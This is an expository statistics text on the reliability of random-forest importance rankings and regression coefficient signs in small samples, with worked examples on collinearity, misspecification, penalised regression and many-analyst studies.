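A model can predict who is ill by adding up evidence from many genes. The contributions of the *N*₁ relevant genes all point the same way, so their total grows in proportion to *N*₁. The contributions of the *N*₀ irrelevant genes partly cancel, so the noise grows only in proportion to √*N*₀. Prediction can therefore work if *N*₁ grows as fast as √*N*₀.

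Attribution requires judging each gene separately. If irrelevant genes vastly outnumber relevant ones, most high-scoring genes will be irrelevant ones that scored well by chance. So, as Efron shows, the number of relevant genes (*N*₁) has to grow in proportion to the number of irrelevant ones (*N*₀) for attribution to work.

His formulas can be applied to a study of 50 patients and 50 controls, where *z* is the difference between the groups on one feature divided by its standard error. If *z* averages 0 for irrelevant features and 1 for real ones, a value of 3 is about 12 times as likely for a real feature as for an irrelevant one.

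| Irrelevant features | Real features | Prediction error | Share of features with *z* = 3 that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 9% | 55% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 6% | 11% |

The second study predicts better than the first, but nearly nine in ten of its features with a *z* of 3 are irrelevant.

The argument assumes very many independent features with equally weak effects. We can infer little from it about a table of ten clinical measurements, where two or three strong features may stand out even with 100 patients. But the hepatitis data show that when features can substitute for one another, it can be hard to tell which ones matter even in a small table.

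### When the order of the patients mattered

Efron also found that the forest's accuracy depended on how he divided the men. When he trained it on those with the lowest ID numbers and tested it on the other 51, it misclassified 12 of them (24%). Efron suspects that the study enrolled the men roughly in order of ID number and that its methods changed slightly over time. If so, some genes may have ranked highly partly because of how the laboratory processed the samples. A random split hides this problem because it puts men from every period in both halves.

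Efron illustrated the risk with 400 simulated people who joined a study one per day. Each of 200 genes differed between the treatment and control groups only during occasional 30-day episodes. He chose the direction of the difference at random for each episode, so the same gene could be higher in the treatment group during one episode and lower during another. A forest had an error rate of 19% with a random test set, but 45% when the test set was the last 80 days, which is not much better than guessing.

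### Random numbers in place of chemistry

A dispute among chemists in 2018 showed that a random forest can predict well even if its features have no scientific meaning. In *Predicting reaction performance in C–N cross-coupling using machine learning*, Ahneman, Estrada and colleagues (2018) studied a palladium-catalysed reaction that joins a carbon atom to a nitrogen atom. A robot ran 4,608 reactions, including controls, with different combinations of starting material, ligand, base and additive (a molecule that might interfere with the reaction).

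The researchers described each reaction with 120 calculated properties and trained a forest on 70% of the data. Its typical error on the rest was 7.8 percentage points of yield, far lower than linear regression's. A forest trained on only 5% of the data, about 230 reactions, was still more accurate than a linear regression trained on 70%.

To rank the properties, the team shuffled each one and retrained the forest. Four of the five highest-ranked properties described the additive. The team inferred that some additives reacted with the palladium, and a laboratory test showed that one of them did.

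In a *Comment* on the paper, Chuang and Keiser (2018) replaced the chemical properties with random numbers and reported that the study's tests could not distinguish the resulting models from those trained on real chemistry. Random numbers can work because they identify molecules. If each additive has its own number, a forest can learn that reactions with a particular number have low yields. A random split makes this easier because every additive in the test set also appears many times in the training set. In such a test, a property can rank highly just because it identifies a molecule.

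Estrada, Ahneman and colleagues (2018), in *Response to Comment*, answered that chemical properties did significantly better than random numbers when the forest predicted reactions outside its training sample. In a later, stricter test from the same laboratory, Żurański, Martinez Alvarado and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Reaction Yields via Supervised Learning*, left out all the reactions of one additive at a time. The forest with chemical properties still beat the one with random numbers, but only by 2% to 6%. On a second data set, with 740 reactions and 37 alcohols, no method did significantly better than the simple baselines.

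Żurański and colleagues also replaced one property of the additive at a time with random numbers and retrained the forest. Most of these replacements did not make predictions worse by a statistically significant amount, because other properties carried similar information. Replacing all the additive's properties together clearly made predictions worse. The evidence that the additive mattered was therefore stronger than the evidence for the ranking of its individual properties.

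The top-ranked property, a calculated signal from one carbon atom, also shows why a ranking should include the direction of each effect. In Żurański and colleagues' partial dependence plot, predicted yield was higher for additives with a high signal. A reader might conclude the reverse from the 2018 laboratory test, because the additive that reacted with palladium had the highest signal of the eight in the test set.

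The later analysis included 3,955 reactions, many more than most laboratories can run, but only 22 additives. The ranking of the additives' properties was therefore based on just 22 different molecules. More reactions with the same additives would not have solved this problem.

### How rankings change as the sample shrinks

Even a correctly specified regression can rank features in the wrong order when there are few cases. Suppose two independent, standardised features have true coefficients of 0.5 and 0.4, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of each coefficient is then about 1/√*n*. The regression ranks the weaker feature first about 8% of the time with 400 cases, 24% with 100 and 36% with 25. A random forest must also estimate the shape of each relationship, so it will probably do no better on data like these.

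Few studies have directly measured how reliable forest importance rankings are in small samples. Genuer and colleagues compared simulated data sets of 500 and 100 cases, growing 50 forests on each. The data had six predictive features and up to 494 noise features. With 500 cases, the noise features scored about zero, and the order within each of two groups of predictive features stayed the same. With 100 cases, the scores varied more between forests, and one of the six predictive features was indistinguishable from noise when there were 200 features in total. Two were indistinguishable from noise when there were 500.

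Part of the problem was the default number of features considered at each split. With 500 features, the default is 22, so there is about a 24% chance that they include at least one of the six real features. For the data with 100 cases and 200 features, Genuer and colleagues let each split consider all 200 features instead of 14 and raised the number of trees from 500 to 2,000. Every forest then ranked the six real features in the same order.

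However, each set of 50 forests used the same cases, so the forests in a set differed only because of the algorithm's random choices. A new sample of 100 cases would have added further variation. In their 2007 experiments, Strobl and colleagues drew new cases each time. With 120 cases and a modest real effect, such as 40% against 60%, their ordinary forest usually ranked a noise feature first.

### What repetition and testing can repair

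**Repeated fits** with different random seeds show how much a ranking depends on the algorithm's random choices, but not how it would change with different patients. Growing more trees reduces the variation between fits. Genuer and colleagues ran their selection procedure five times on the prostate data that Efron later used. Each run chose six to ten genes for prediction, and five genes appeared in every set. The leading genes were therefore fairly repeatable, although Efron showed that a forest could still predict well without them.

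**Resampling the cases** gives a better idea of how the ranking would vary between samples. Subsampling without replacement is safer for this purpose than bootstrapping. If a researcher grows a forest on a bootstrap sample, copies of one patient can be in both a tree's training data and its out-of-bag data, so the tree is partly tested on patients it was trained on. However, each subsample has fewer cases than the full data set, so its ranking will be less stable.

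Permutation tests can show whether a feature's score is higher than chance would produce. The researcher shuffles the outcomes, trains a new forest and records every feature's score, then repeats this many times. The researcher then compares each feature's original score with its own scores on shuffled data, so having many categories gives a feature no advantage. But shoe size could still pass the test as a predictor of children's reading scores, because both increase with age.

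Researchers should not use the scaled importance score in randomForest to test significance, a use Strobl warns against. The score looks like a test statistic because the software divides the raw score by a standard error. But its size depends on the number of trees, so a researcher could increase it without collecting data on more patients.

Confidence intervals for scores or ranks can show that the second-ranked feature is indistinguishable from the tenth, but they do not correct a biased score. If impurity importance is inflated for a noise feature with 50 categories, more data may only produce a narrower interval around the wrong value. Resampling the data from Efron's 102 men would also reproduce any change in laboratory methods that affected the original study. Researchers would need samples from another hospital or a later period to find out whether the same genes still rank highly.

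## Can the sign of a coefficient be trusted in small samples?

Unlike an importance score, a regression coefficient has a sign, but the sign can mislead. With few cases, chance can reverse it. The sign can also mislead if the coefficient measures a different relationship from the one the researcher had in mind, or if the equation does not fit the data. Collecting more cases reduces only the errors due to chance.

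### Wrong signs by chance

Suppose a feature's true coefficient is 0.2 and its standard error is 0.4. Estimates from different samples are roughly normally distributed around 0.2, and zero is half a standard error below that mean. The estimate is therefore negative in about 31% of samples.

Reporting only significant estimates removes most of these errors. At the 5% level, an estimate is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here means above 0.78 or below −0.78. About 7.2% of samples give an estimate above 0.78 and 0.7% give one below −0.78, so about 9% of the significant estimates have the wrong sign. In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) call a significant estimate with the wrong sign a Type S error. The significant estimates are also at least 3.9 times the size of the true coefficient, and 4.8 times on average.

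The risk depends on the ratio of the true coefficient to its standard error. The table also gives the power, which is the probability of a significant result.

| True coefficient, in standard errors | Estimates with the wrong sign | Power | Significant estimates with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 8% | 9% |
| 0.65 | 26% | 10% | 5% |
| 1 | 16% | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | 2% | 52% | under 0.01% |
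| 2.8 | 0.3% | 80% | about one in a million |

Wrong signs among significant results become a serious problem when power is below about 10%. For a true effect to go from 0.5 standard errors to 2, a study needs 16 times as many cases, for example 400 patients instead of 25.

Researchers don't know the true coefficient, so they have to assume a plausible size. Gelman and Carlin advise taking it from earlier research, because a significant estimate from a small study is probably too large. They apply this to a survey in which 56% of the most attractive parents' first children were girls, compared with 48% for other parents, a difference with a standard error of 3.3 percentage points. Earlier research on sex ratios suggested a true difference well under one point, but even if it were one point, 19% of significant results would have the wrong sign. The survey's 2,972 respondents were still a small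 sample for such a small effect.

*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that these calculations have limited use and that testing against a minimum effect is more practical. In the earlier exercise example, the interval ran from −2.7 to −0.3 symptom points per hour. If the smallest effect that matters is one point per hour, the sign of the association is fairly clear, but the data do not establish that the association is large enough to matter. Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin*, writes that he would not usually use the calculations because he prefers not to summarise results by their significance.

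### Signs that depend on the other features

A coefficient can also have the opposite sign to the feature's simple correlation with the outcome, as height did in the fish data. Suppose that house prices have a correlation of 0.6 with floor area and 0.4 with the number of rooms, and that area and rooms have a correlation of 0.8 with each other. For two standardised features, the coefficients are:

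$$b_1 = \frac{r_1 - \rho\, r_2}{1-\rho^2}, \qquad b_2 = \frac{r_2 - \rho\, r_1}{1-\rho^2}$$

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the features' correlations with the outcome, and *ρ* is their correlation with each other. The coefficient for area is (0.6 − 0.8 × 0.4) / 0.36, or 0.78. For rooms it is (0.4 − 0.8 × 0.6) / 0.36, or −0.22.

Both signs of the coefficient for rooms are correct. Houses with more rooms generally cost more because they are usually bigger. Among houses of the same area, those with more rooms have smaller rooms and cost less. Somebody who knows only the number of rooms should use the positive association to guess the price. The negative one is more relevant to an owner thinking of dividing a large room in two.

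*Oh No! I Got the Wrong Sign! What Should I Do?* (Kennedy, 2005) describes a regression of house prices in which having a family room had a negative coefficient. The regression also included floor area, so the coefficient measured the difference in price between houses of equal size, where a family room leaves less space for everything else. To estimate the value of adding a 600-square-foot family room, a researcher has to combine the family room coefficient with the estimated effect of 600 extra square feet.

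Correlation between features also makes the coefficients less precise. It multiplies each standard error by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}$$

compared with uncorrelated features and the same amount of noise. The factor is 1.15 at a correlation of 0.5, 1.67 at 0.8 and 2.29 at 0.9. At 0.8, a researcher needs about 2.8 times as many cases to get the same precision. The reason is that few houses have many rooms for their area or few rooms for their area, and only those houses help to separate the two features.

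With 100 houses, the 95% interval for the rooms coefficient would run from about −0.49 to 0.04. With 25 houses, about one sample in five would give a positive coefficient. The researcher would need about 140 houses for an estimate of −0.22 to be significant.

In *Sign Hacking with Auxiliary Variable Exploration in the Age of Big Data*, Hu and Yang (2026) simulated regressions with two features that both had positive coefficients and a noise variance of 0.5. The table shows how often both estimates had the correct sign in 100 simulated samples.

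| True coefficients | Cases | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.2 | 20 | 73% | 71% | 40% |
| 0.2 and 0.2 | 30 | 86% | 82% | 49% |
| 0.2 and 0.2 | 100 | 98% | 98% | 83% |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 20 | 100% | 97% | 79% |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With 100 cases, the signs were reliable unless the effects were weak and the features were nearly interchangeable. The conditions were favourable, because the regression used the right equation and had only two features.

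*S values* (Leamer, 2015) separates uncertainty due to the limited sample from uncertainty about which features to include. Leamer's rule helps with the second kind. Dropping a feature can reverse the sign of another feature's coefficient only if the dropped feature has the larger *t* statistic in absolute value. With 100 houses, the *t* statistics are about 5.8 for area and −1.7 for rooms, so dropping rooms cannot reverse the sign for area. Dropping area does make the coefficient for rooms positive.

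### Features that only cancel noise

A feature can have a large coefficient even if it has no association with the outcome at all. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example with two channels of a brain recording. The first contains the signal of interest plus interference from the heartbeat, and the second contains only the heartbeat:

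$$x_1 = \text{signal} + \text{heartbeat}, \qquad x_2 = \text{heartbeat}$$

Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal best, so the weights are +1 and −1. The weight of −1 is right for prediction, but it does not mean that activity in the second channel falls as the signal rises, because that channel does not respond to the signal.

The channel that looks useless can even get the larger weight. In another of their examples, the first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the class that the model has to predict, and the second has a correlation of 0.04. The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, and its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the class.

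Haufe and colleagues recommend converting the weights into a pattern that shows how strongly, and in which direction, each channel reflects the model's output. In the linear case, each entry in the pattern is the covariance between a channel and the output. In both examples, the second channel's entry becomes zero. Unlike a regression coefficient, however, the pattern describes how each feature varies with the output when nothing else is held fixed, so it would give the number of rooms a positive sign.

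Using a random forest would not avoid the problem. Haufe and colleagues note that non-linear models are equally hard to interpret in this respect, and a forest that learned to subtract the heartbeat would rank the second channel as important.

### Curved effects entered as straight lines

Researchers often add control features to a regression to hold them fixed while studying another feature. If a control has a curved relationship with the outcome, entering it as a linear term may not hold it fixed properly.

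Take eight equally common types of patient, who differ in the severity of their injury and their dose of a painkiller:

| Severity | Lower dose | Pain at lower dose | Higher dose | Pain at higher dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 9 | 20 | 11 | 18 |

At every level of severity, two extra units of painkiller go with two points less pain, so the correct coefficient for dose is −1. But a linear regression of pain on dose and severity gives dose a coefficient of +0.5. The sign is wrong because pain and dose both rise increasingly fast with severity. A straight line in severity underestimates both for patients with the mildest and the most severe injuries, and these shared errors produce a positive coefficient for dose.

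More patients would not correct the sign. With 100 patients of these types, the usual formula gives a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.8, which excludes both zero and the true value. Adding severity squared to the regression changes the coefficient to exactly −1.

In *Let's Put Garbage-Can Regressions and Garbage-Can Probits Where They Belong*, Achen (2005) argues that many social scientists wrongly believe that putting a long list of variables into a linear equation controls for them. He considers such regressions likely to be inaccurate without intensive analysis of the data. In *The Bias from Misspecification of Control Variables as Linear*, Goff (2014) shows that entering a control with a curved effect as a straight line can cause more bias than leaving it out, although the bias can also disappear. In the painkiller table, entering severity as a straight line is better than omitting it,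 which gives dose a coefficient of about +1.8.

According to *Linear Regression in a Nonlinear World* (2025), researchers should mainly check whether the control is linearly related to the feature they are studying, rather than to the outcome. If dose had risen in a straight line with severity, the regression would have given dose the correct coefficient of −1 even though pain followed a curve. A plot of dose against severity would reveal the problem here and is easy to draw with 100 patients, but the relationships are harder to see with ten controls.

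The feature of interest may also have a curved effect, and the sign of its slope then depends on which cases are in the data, as with the U-shaped relationship. *Interpretation of Linear Regression Coefficients under Mean Model Miss-Specification* (2014) gives the example of the curve 1 + *x* + *x*², for which the best straight line has a slope of +1 if *x* is normally distributed around 0 and −1 if it is normally distributed around −1. Two hospitals with different patients could therefore report opposite signs for the same relationship, both with narrow intervals. Vowels (2020), in *Misspecification and Unreliable Interpretations in Psychology and Social Science*, warns that replication cannot identify such errors and that larger samples may only reinforce them.

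Achen's *Palpating the Cat* presents five regressions on 16 US presidential elections. Three of them include economic growth, with coefficients of 0.22, −0.30 and 0.05 depending on the other variables. The standard errors are about 1.6, so none of the three signs can be trusted. The predictions for the next election also varied, from a loss by 7.3 points to a win by 5.5. Achen advises using few explanatory variables, examining them closely and comparing groups in which the causes are likely to be the same.

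### Choosing features on the same data

Many researchers try several sets of features and report the regression that looks best. Some pure-noise features will pass a significance test by chance, as in the earlier example of leakage, and their coefficients are as likely to be positive as negative.

Real features also look stronger after selection, because they are more likely to pass the test in samples that exaggerate their effects. The usual confidence intervals don't account for this, so they are too narrow. Selection also changes which other features the model holds fixed when estimating each coefficient. In the hepatitis study, ten bootstrap samples produced ten different lists of selected features.

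Hu and Yang studied what someone could achieve by deliberately searching for a particular sign. They added one column of random numbers at a time to their two-feature regression. With 20 cases, true coefficients of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.1, about one random column in 50 reversed the sign of the first coefficient but not the second. With 100 cases, hardly any did. The reversed coefficients were almost never significant, so readers who check the intervals have some protection.

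A search through real data was more successful. In measurements of gene activity from 120 rats, one gene had a coefficient of −0.018 in a regression with 16 controls. Hu and Yang searched 19,007 other measurements and found one that changed the coefficient to 0.214, which was significant at the 10% level. The new regression also fitted better by a standard criterion. But the original coefficient had a standard error of 0.119, so the first regression had not established a negative sign, and the 95% interval after the search still included zero.

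Selection can similarly produce misleading signs without any intention to deceive. Kennedy sees unexpected signs as useful clues to mistakes, but he warns against adjusting a model until it fits the peculiarities of the data. In one of his examples, a regression on the 50 US states and the District of Columbia associated more doctors with higher infant mortality. The District has many doctors and areas of extreme poverty, and removing it eliminated the unexpected association. In another example, the association between bad weather and share prices changed sign depending on how bad weather was defined.

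Researchers who investigate only the signs they dislike tend to confirm what they already believed. They can avoid this by choosing the features in advance, or by selecting them on one part of the data and estimating the coefficients on another. Splitting 100 cases in half makes the standard errors about 1.4 times as large.

### How penalties change signs and intervals

Penalised regressions make coefficients more stable in small samples, but a penalty can change a sign. For two standardised features, ridge regression with penalty *λ* gives the second feature the coefficient:

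$$b_2 = \frac{(1+\lambda)\,r_2 - \rho\, r_1}{(1+\lambda)^2-\rho^2}$$

For the houses, the results are:

| Ridge penalty *λ* | Floor area | Number of rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | −0.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | −0.07 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | +0.07 |

As the penalty grows, the signs of ridge regression coefficients come to match those of each predictor's simple correlation with the outcome. Researchers usually choose the penalty that predicts best in cross-validation, so the sign for rooms could depend on how the software happened to divide the houses into folds. That sign therefore may not show how rooms relate to the outcome among houses of equal area.

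With the lasso, by contrast, even a small penalty sets the coefficient for rooms in the same data to exactly zero, and larger penalties leave it there. The zero means that rooms add too little to the prediction to justify the penalty, not that they have no association with price. If two features are nearly interchangeable, the lasso may keep one in one sample and the other in a slightly different sample.

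Because both penalties shrink the estimates toward zero, adding and subtracting two standard errors does not give a valid 95% interval for the true coefficient. Bootstrapping shows how much the penalised estimate varies but does not remove this bias. There are intervals designed for use after the lasso, but they rely on further assumptions and can be very wide in small samples.

Firth's penalty addresses a problem in logistic regression. Suppose that all five patients with a rare symptom died, as did 15 of the 45 without it. The fit keeps improving as the coefficient for the symptom grows, so ordinary logistic regression has no finite estimate. With this single yes-or-no feature, Firth's method is equivalent to adding half a case to each of the four groups:

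$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{5.5/0.5}{15.5/30.5} \approx 22$$

The estimate is now finite and still positive. Researchers usually calculate its interval from the shape of the penalised likelihood, because the interval is rarely symmetrical.

With very few cases, even Firth's penalty can reverse the sign. If the only patient who took a drug survived, and one of the 100 patients who did not take it died, the ordinary coefficient for the drug is infinitely negative. Firth's method gives an odds ratio of about 22, which implies that the drug raises the risk of death. One patient is too few to tell whether the drug is harmful, and a valid confidence interval would include odds ratios both below and above 1.

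### The Table 2 fallacy

Medical papers often describe the patients in Table 1 and list a regression's coefficients in Table 2. Epidemiologists use the term "Table 2 fallacy" for the mistake of reading all these coefficients as the same kind of effect.

For example, suppose that each weekly hour of exercise lowers body weight by 0.5 kg and that each extra kilogram raises a joint-pain score by 1 point. Exercise also strains the joints, which adds 0.2 points per hour. The total effect of an hour of exercise is −0.5 + 0.2, or −0.3 points.

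A regression of pain on exercise and weight gives exercise a coefficient of +0.2. The coefficient is positive because the regression compares people of the same weight, which leaves out the benefit of losing weight. Exercise reduces pain overall, so a patient who stopped exercising because of this coefficient would end up in more pain. The coefficient for weight, in the same table, is 1. Unlike the exercise coefficient, it is a total effect (of one kilogram), because the regression adjusts for exercise, which affects both weight and pain.

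To find the total effect of exercise, the researcher should leave weight out of the regression. A study of several causes may need a separate regression for each.

Even then, the coefficients are effects only if the researcher has measured and correctly adjusted for everything that would distort the comparison. If an unrecorded illness causes both weight gain and joint pain, the regression on weight and exercise gives the wrong effect for weight. It also gives the wrong effect for exercise, because among people of the same weight, those who exercise more are more likely to have the illness. These estimates can be wrong even when their confidence intervals are narrow.

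### The same regression a year later

You can test a coefficient's sign directly by fitting the same regression to new cases. Efron did this with two years of data on very sick newborn babies at an African facility. He fitted a logistic regression to each year separately, using 11 standardised features to predict death. The first year had 812 babies, of whom 207 died, and the second had 246.

| Feature, as labelled in the data | Year 1 | Standard error, year 1 | Year 2 |
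|---|---|---|---|
| gest (gestational age) | −0.47 | 0.16 | −0.65 |
| ap (Apgar score) | −0.58 | 0.11 | −0.27 |
| bwei (body weight) | −0.49 | 0.16 | −0.19 |
| resp | 0.78 | 0.14 | 1.13 |
| cpap | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| ment | 1.10 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| rate | −0.09 | 0.18 | −0.47 |
| hr | 0.01 | 0.11 | −0.02 |
| head | 0.10 | 0.11 | −0.20 |
| gen | −0.001 | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| temp | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.16 |

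The first six features were significant in the first year, and all six kept their signs in the second. Only "hr" and "head" changed sign, and both had been within one standard error of zero. The sizes of the coefficients were less stable. The coefficient for "ment" fell by more than half, and the correlation between the two years' coefficients was 0.79.

The second year's estimates were much less precise because the sample was smaller, at 246 babies. If the standard errors grew as expected for a sample that size, only "gest" and "resp" would have been significant in that year alone. The other four coefficients had the same signs as in the first year, even though the second year's sample was probably too small to establish them.

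This is encouraging evidence for regression, but the first year had about 19 deaths per feature, far more than many small studies have. The babies also came from the same facility in both years, so any confounding or misspecification could have produced the same wrong sign twice.

### When many analysts use the same data

A confidence interval reflects the chance involved in drawing a sample, but not the different choices another researcher might have made with the same data, such as which controls to include and which cases to exclude.

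Many-analyst studies measure this second source of variation by giving one data set and one question to many teams. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau and colleagues asked 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. A quarter of the estimates were significantly negative, 17% were significantly positive, and 58% were not significant.

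Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023) point out in *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes* that 90% of the standardised estimates were between −0.037 and 0.037. The teams disagreed about the sign, but nearly all found an association close to zero. Significance was a poor guide to direction here because a tiny estimate can be significant in either direction in a large enough data set, depending on the analyst's choices.

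*Same data, different analysts* (Gould, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) was a similar study in ecology with 174 teams. It used two unpublished data sets, one on whether blue tit nestlings grow less when they have more siblings, and the other on grass cover and the number of new eucalyptus seedlings. Some teams found strong effects, others found weak ones, and some found effects in the opposite direction to the average. Gould and colleagues could not explain the outlying results by unusual sets of variables, the use of random effects (terms that allow for differences between groups of cases) or poor ratings from peer reviewers.

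Teams sometimes disagree because they answer different questions. *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, a more recent many-analyst study, describes how sociologists re-analyzed an earlier project on football. They identified four interpretations of the research question and attributed the varied results to the question being unclear. Two analysts who hold different variables fixed can get opposite signs without either making a mistake, as with the number of rooms in a house.

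A researcher with a small sample can imitate these studies by listing the reasonable sets of controls in advance and fitting a regression with each. If the coefficient's sign changes between regressions, the researcher should report the change, even if the preferred regression has a narrow interval.

### Intervals and undetermined signs

Regression's best safeguard against these problems is its standard output, which shows when chance could have produced the sign. In the exercise example with 25 patients, the confidence interval included zero, so the researcher should report that the direction is undetermined. The interval for the number of rooms also reflects the uncertainty added by collinearity, because the standard error includes it.

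The warning is reliable only if the model is adequate. In the painkiller table, the interval from 0.2 to 0.8 was entirely positive, although the true coefficient was −1. "Sandwich" standard errors, which *Models as Approximations* (2015) discusses, remain valid in large samples when the true relationship is curved. But they measure the uncertainty of the best straight-line approximation, whose slope for dose is still +0.5 here. They also rely on large-sample theory, which may not hold with 50 cases.

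Before relying on a sign, a researcher can plot the features against each other, add a squared term for each main control and see whether the coefficient's interval moves across zero. In the painkiller example, one squared term would have exposed the error. With eight controls, 30 patients would be too few to test all the possible curves, so the interval would be only as reliable as the researcher's reasons for assuming straight lines.

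## Do forests and regressions agree when fitted to the same data?

Many applied researchers fit both a forest and a regression and treat agreement between them as support for their findings. Comparing directions is more informative than comparing unsigned rankings. The table lists five studies that fitted both kinds of model. The diabetes and goat studies are larger than most small-sample research, but their comparisons are typical.

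| Outcome | Cases | Features | Test of accuracy | More accurate model | Direction from the forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contraceptive use | 387 | 12 | Out-of-bag cases for the forest, training cases for the regressions | Forest | None |
| Binge eating and weight after treatment | 191 | 42 | Cross-validation and bootstrapping | Mixed results | None |
| Type 2 diabetes | 1,728 | 92 | Ten-fold cross-validation, forest only | Not compared | SHAP |
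| Change in nurses' compassion | 332 | 12 | Five-fold cross-validation, repeated 100 times | Regression, slightly | SHAP |
| Pregnancy in goats | 920 | About 16 | Ten-fold cross-validation | Regression | SHAP |

### Knowledge about contraception in Ghana

*Contraceptive ever-use among women of reproductive age in Northern Ghana* compares a random forest with logistic regression and the lasso on data from 387 women, 219 of whom had used contraception. The forest's AUC was 0.865, against 0.727 for logistic regression and 0.723 for the lasso. The study tested the regressions on the same women it used to fit them, which inflates their AUCs, so the forest's real advantage may be even larger.

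The lasso kept nine features, all with the same signs as in the logistic regression. Readers can compare the forest's Gini importance with the regression coefficients only by rank. The table shows eight of the 12 features.

| Feature | Number of values | Gini importance | Rank | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude score | 7 | 30.01 | 1 | 1.53 per point | 1.29 to 1.83 |
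| Knowledge score | 6 | 24.68 | 2 | 1.05 per point | 0.85 to 1.30 |
| Education above primary school | 2 | 9.43 | 3 | 2.72 | 1.65 to 4.54 |
| Age group | 3 | 8.96 | 4 | 0.97 | 0.61 to 1.56 |
| Information from a health worker | 2 | 8.71 | 5 | 2.07 | 1.11 to 3.91 |
| Cultural barriers | 2 | 7.85 | 6 | 0.94 | 0.55 to 1.60 |
| Rich rather than poor | 2 | 6.42 | 8 | 0.49 | 0.27 to 0.89 |
| At least one child | 2 | 4.58 | 10 | 2.95 | 1.20 to 7.56 |

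Both models support the importance of attitude. In the logistic regression, its odds ratio of 1.53 per point compounds to about 13 over the full six-point range. The models differ on knowledge, which ranks second in the forest but is far from significant in the regression (p = 0.642).

The researchers suggest that knowledge has a curved effect or matters only in combination with other features, such as a positive attitude or contact with a health worker, but they did not fit the interaction terms that would test for such combinations. They also note that the six questions in the knowledge score are only weakly related to each other, so their associations with contraceptive use might cancel out. But the forest used the same total score as the regressions, so it could not separate the questions either.

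Another possible explanation is that Gini importance is biased towards features with many values. The three features with more than two values rank first, second and fourth. Age group ranks fourth even though its odds ratio is close to 1 and the lasso removed it. Having a child has the largest odds ratio in the regression but ranks tenth, probably because about 90% of the women had children. For the same difference in outcome between the two groups, a 90–10 split reduces impurity only about a third as much as an even split. The three yes-or-no features that divide the women least evenly have the lowest scores.

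The forest may also be using knowledge in place of attitude. By default, a forest with 12 features considers three at each split, so attitude is unavailable at three-quarters of the splits. If the two scores carry similar information, the forest will often split on knowledge instead, while the regression may attribute the effect to attitude. Severe overlap between the scores would have made both coefficients imprecise, but their intervals are fairly narrow for a sample of 387 women.

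Importance bias cannot explain the forest's higher AUC, because splits on noise do not improve predictions for out-of-bag cases. The regressions are probably missing a curve or an interaction, unless duplicate records in the data raised the forest's AUC. That curve or interaction does not have to involve knowledge.

Three checks would help to separate the explanations:

1. Add a shuffled copy of the knowledge score to the data and grow the forest again.
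2. Add a curve for knowledge to the logistic regression, along with its interactions with attitude and health-worker information, and compare cross-validated predictions.
3. Remove attitude from the logistic regression.

| Explanation | Importance of the shuffled copy | Regression with extra terms | Knowledge coefficient without attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve or interaction | Much lower than the real score's | Predicts better | Probably still near zero |
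| Bias towards many values | Close to the real score's | Predicts no better | Still near zero |
| Overlap with attitude | Much lower than the real score's | Predicts no better | Clearly positive |

More than one explanation could be true, and 387 women may be too few to detect a weak interaction. The researchers conclude that regression is still needed for estimates that people can interpret, and that a forest can suggest curves and interactions to test. The second check would be such a test.

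### A forest ranking with signs from a regression

*Machine learning v. traditional regression models predicting treatment outcomes for binge-eating disorder* uses data on 191 patients from a randomised trial. The researchers predicted five outcomes with ordinary regression, a random forest and elastic net, which combines the ridge and lasso penalties. They ranked features by the absolute *t* statistic in the regressions and by permutation importance in the forest.

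They include regression coefficients to show the direction of effects, and state that random forests do not model direction. That is true of the forest's importance scores, but its predictions do model direction.

Weight bias internalisation, the extent to which patients accept negative beliefs about their own weight, ranked highly in all three models. The regression coefficients showed that patients with more of it were less likely to stop binge eating. The written results list "low weight bias internalization" as a top predictor of stopping for all three models. The forest may well have learned the same direction, but its importance score is not evidence that it did. Features that ranked highly only in the forest, such as physical health and interpersonal problems, appear in the text without a direction.

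The sign of the self-esteem coefficient is surprising, because higher self-esteem went with more severe eating-disorder symptoms after treatment. The paper reports a positive correlation of 0.80 between self-esteem and depression scores, so a high score may have meant low self-esteem. Collinearity between the two scores could also have reversed the sign.

The models disagreed more about weight loss. The regressions ranked a rapid response to treatment highly, while the forest ranked self-control and physical health highly. For losing at least 5% of body weight, the forest's top feature was mental health, but the forest had a lower AUC than logistic regression, which is a reason to trust its ranking less.

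No model predicted well under standard cross-validation or bootstrapping. The forest looked excellent only with optimism-corrected bootstrapping, which estimates overfitting by comparing a model's accuracy on a bootstrap sample with its accuracy on the original data. Most of the original patients are also in the bootstrap sample, so a forest overfitted to them scores well on both and the correction is too small. The researchers regard the optimism-corrected results as inflated, conclude that machine learning had a minimal advantage, and interpret the rankings cautiously.

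### Agreement with one-feature regressions

*Data-driven abdominal phenotypes of type 2 diabetes* (Remedios, Cho and colleagues, 2025) used abdominal CT scans of 1,728 patients. Software took 11 measurements of size, shape and density for each of eight structures, such as the pancreas and skeletal muscle. The random forest used these measurements along with age, sex, body mass index (BMI) and whether the scan involved contrast dye. The researchers fitted it to all the patients and separately to the 497 lean, 611 overweight and 620 obese patients. The average AUC was between 0.72 and 0.74 in every group.

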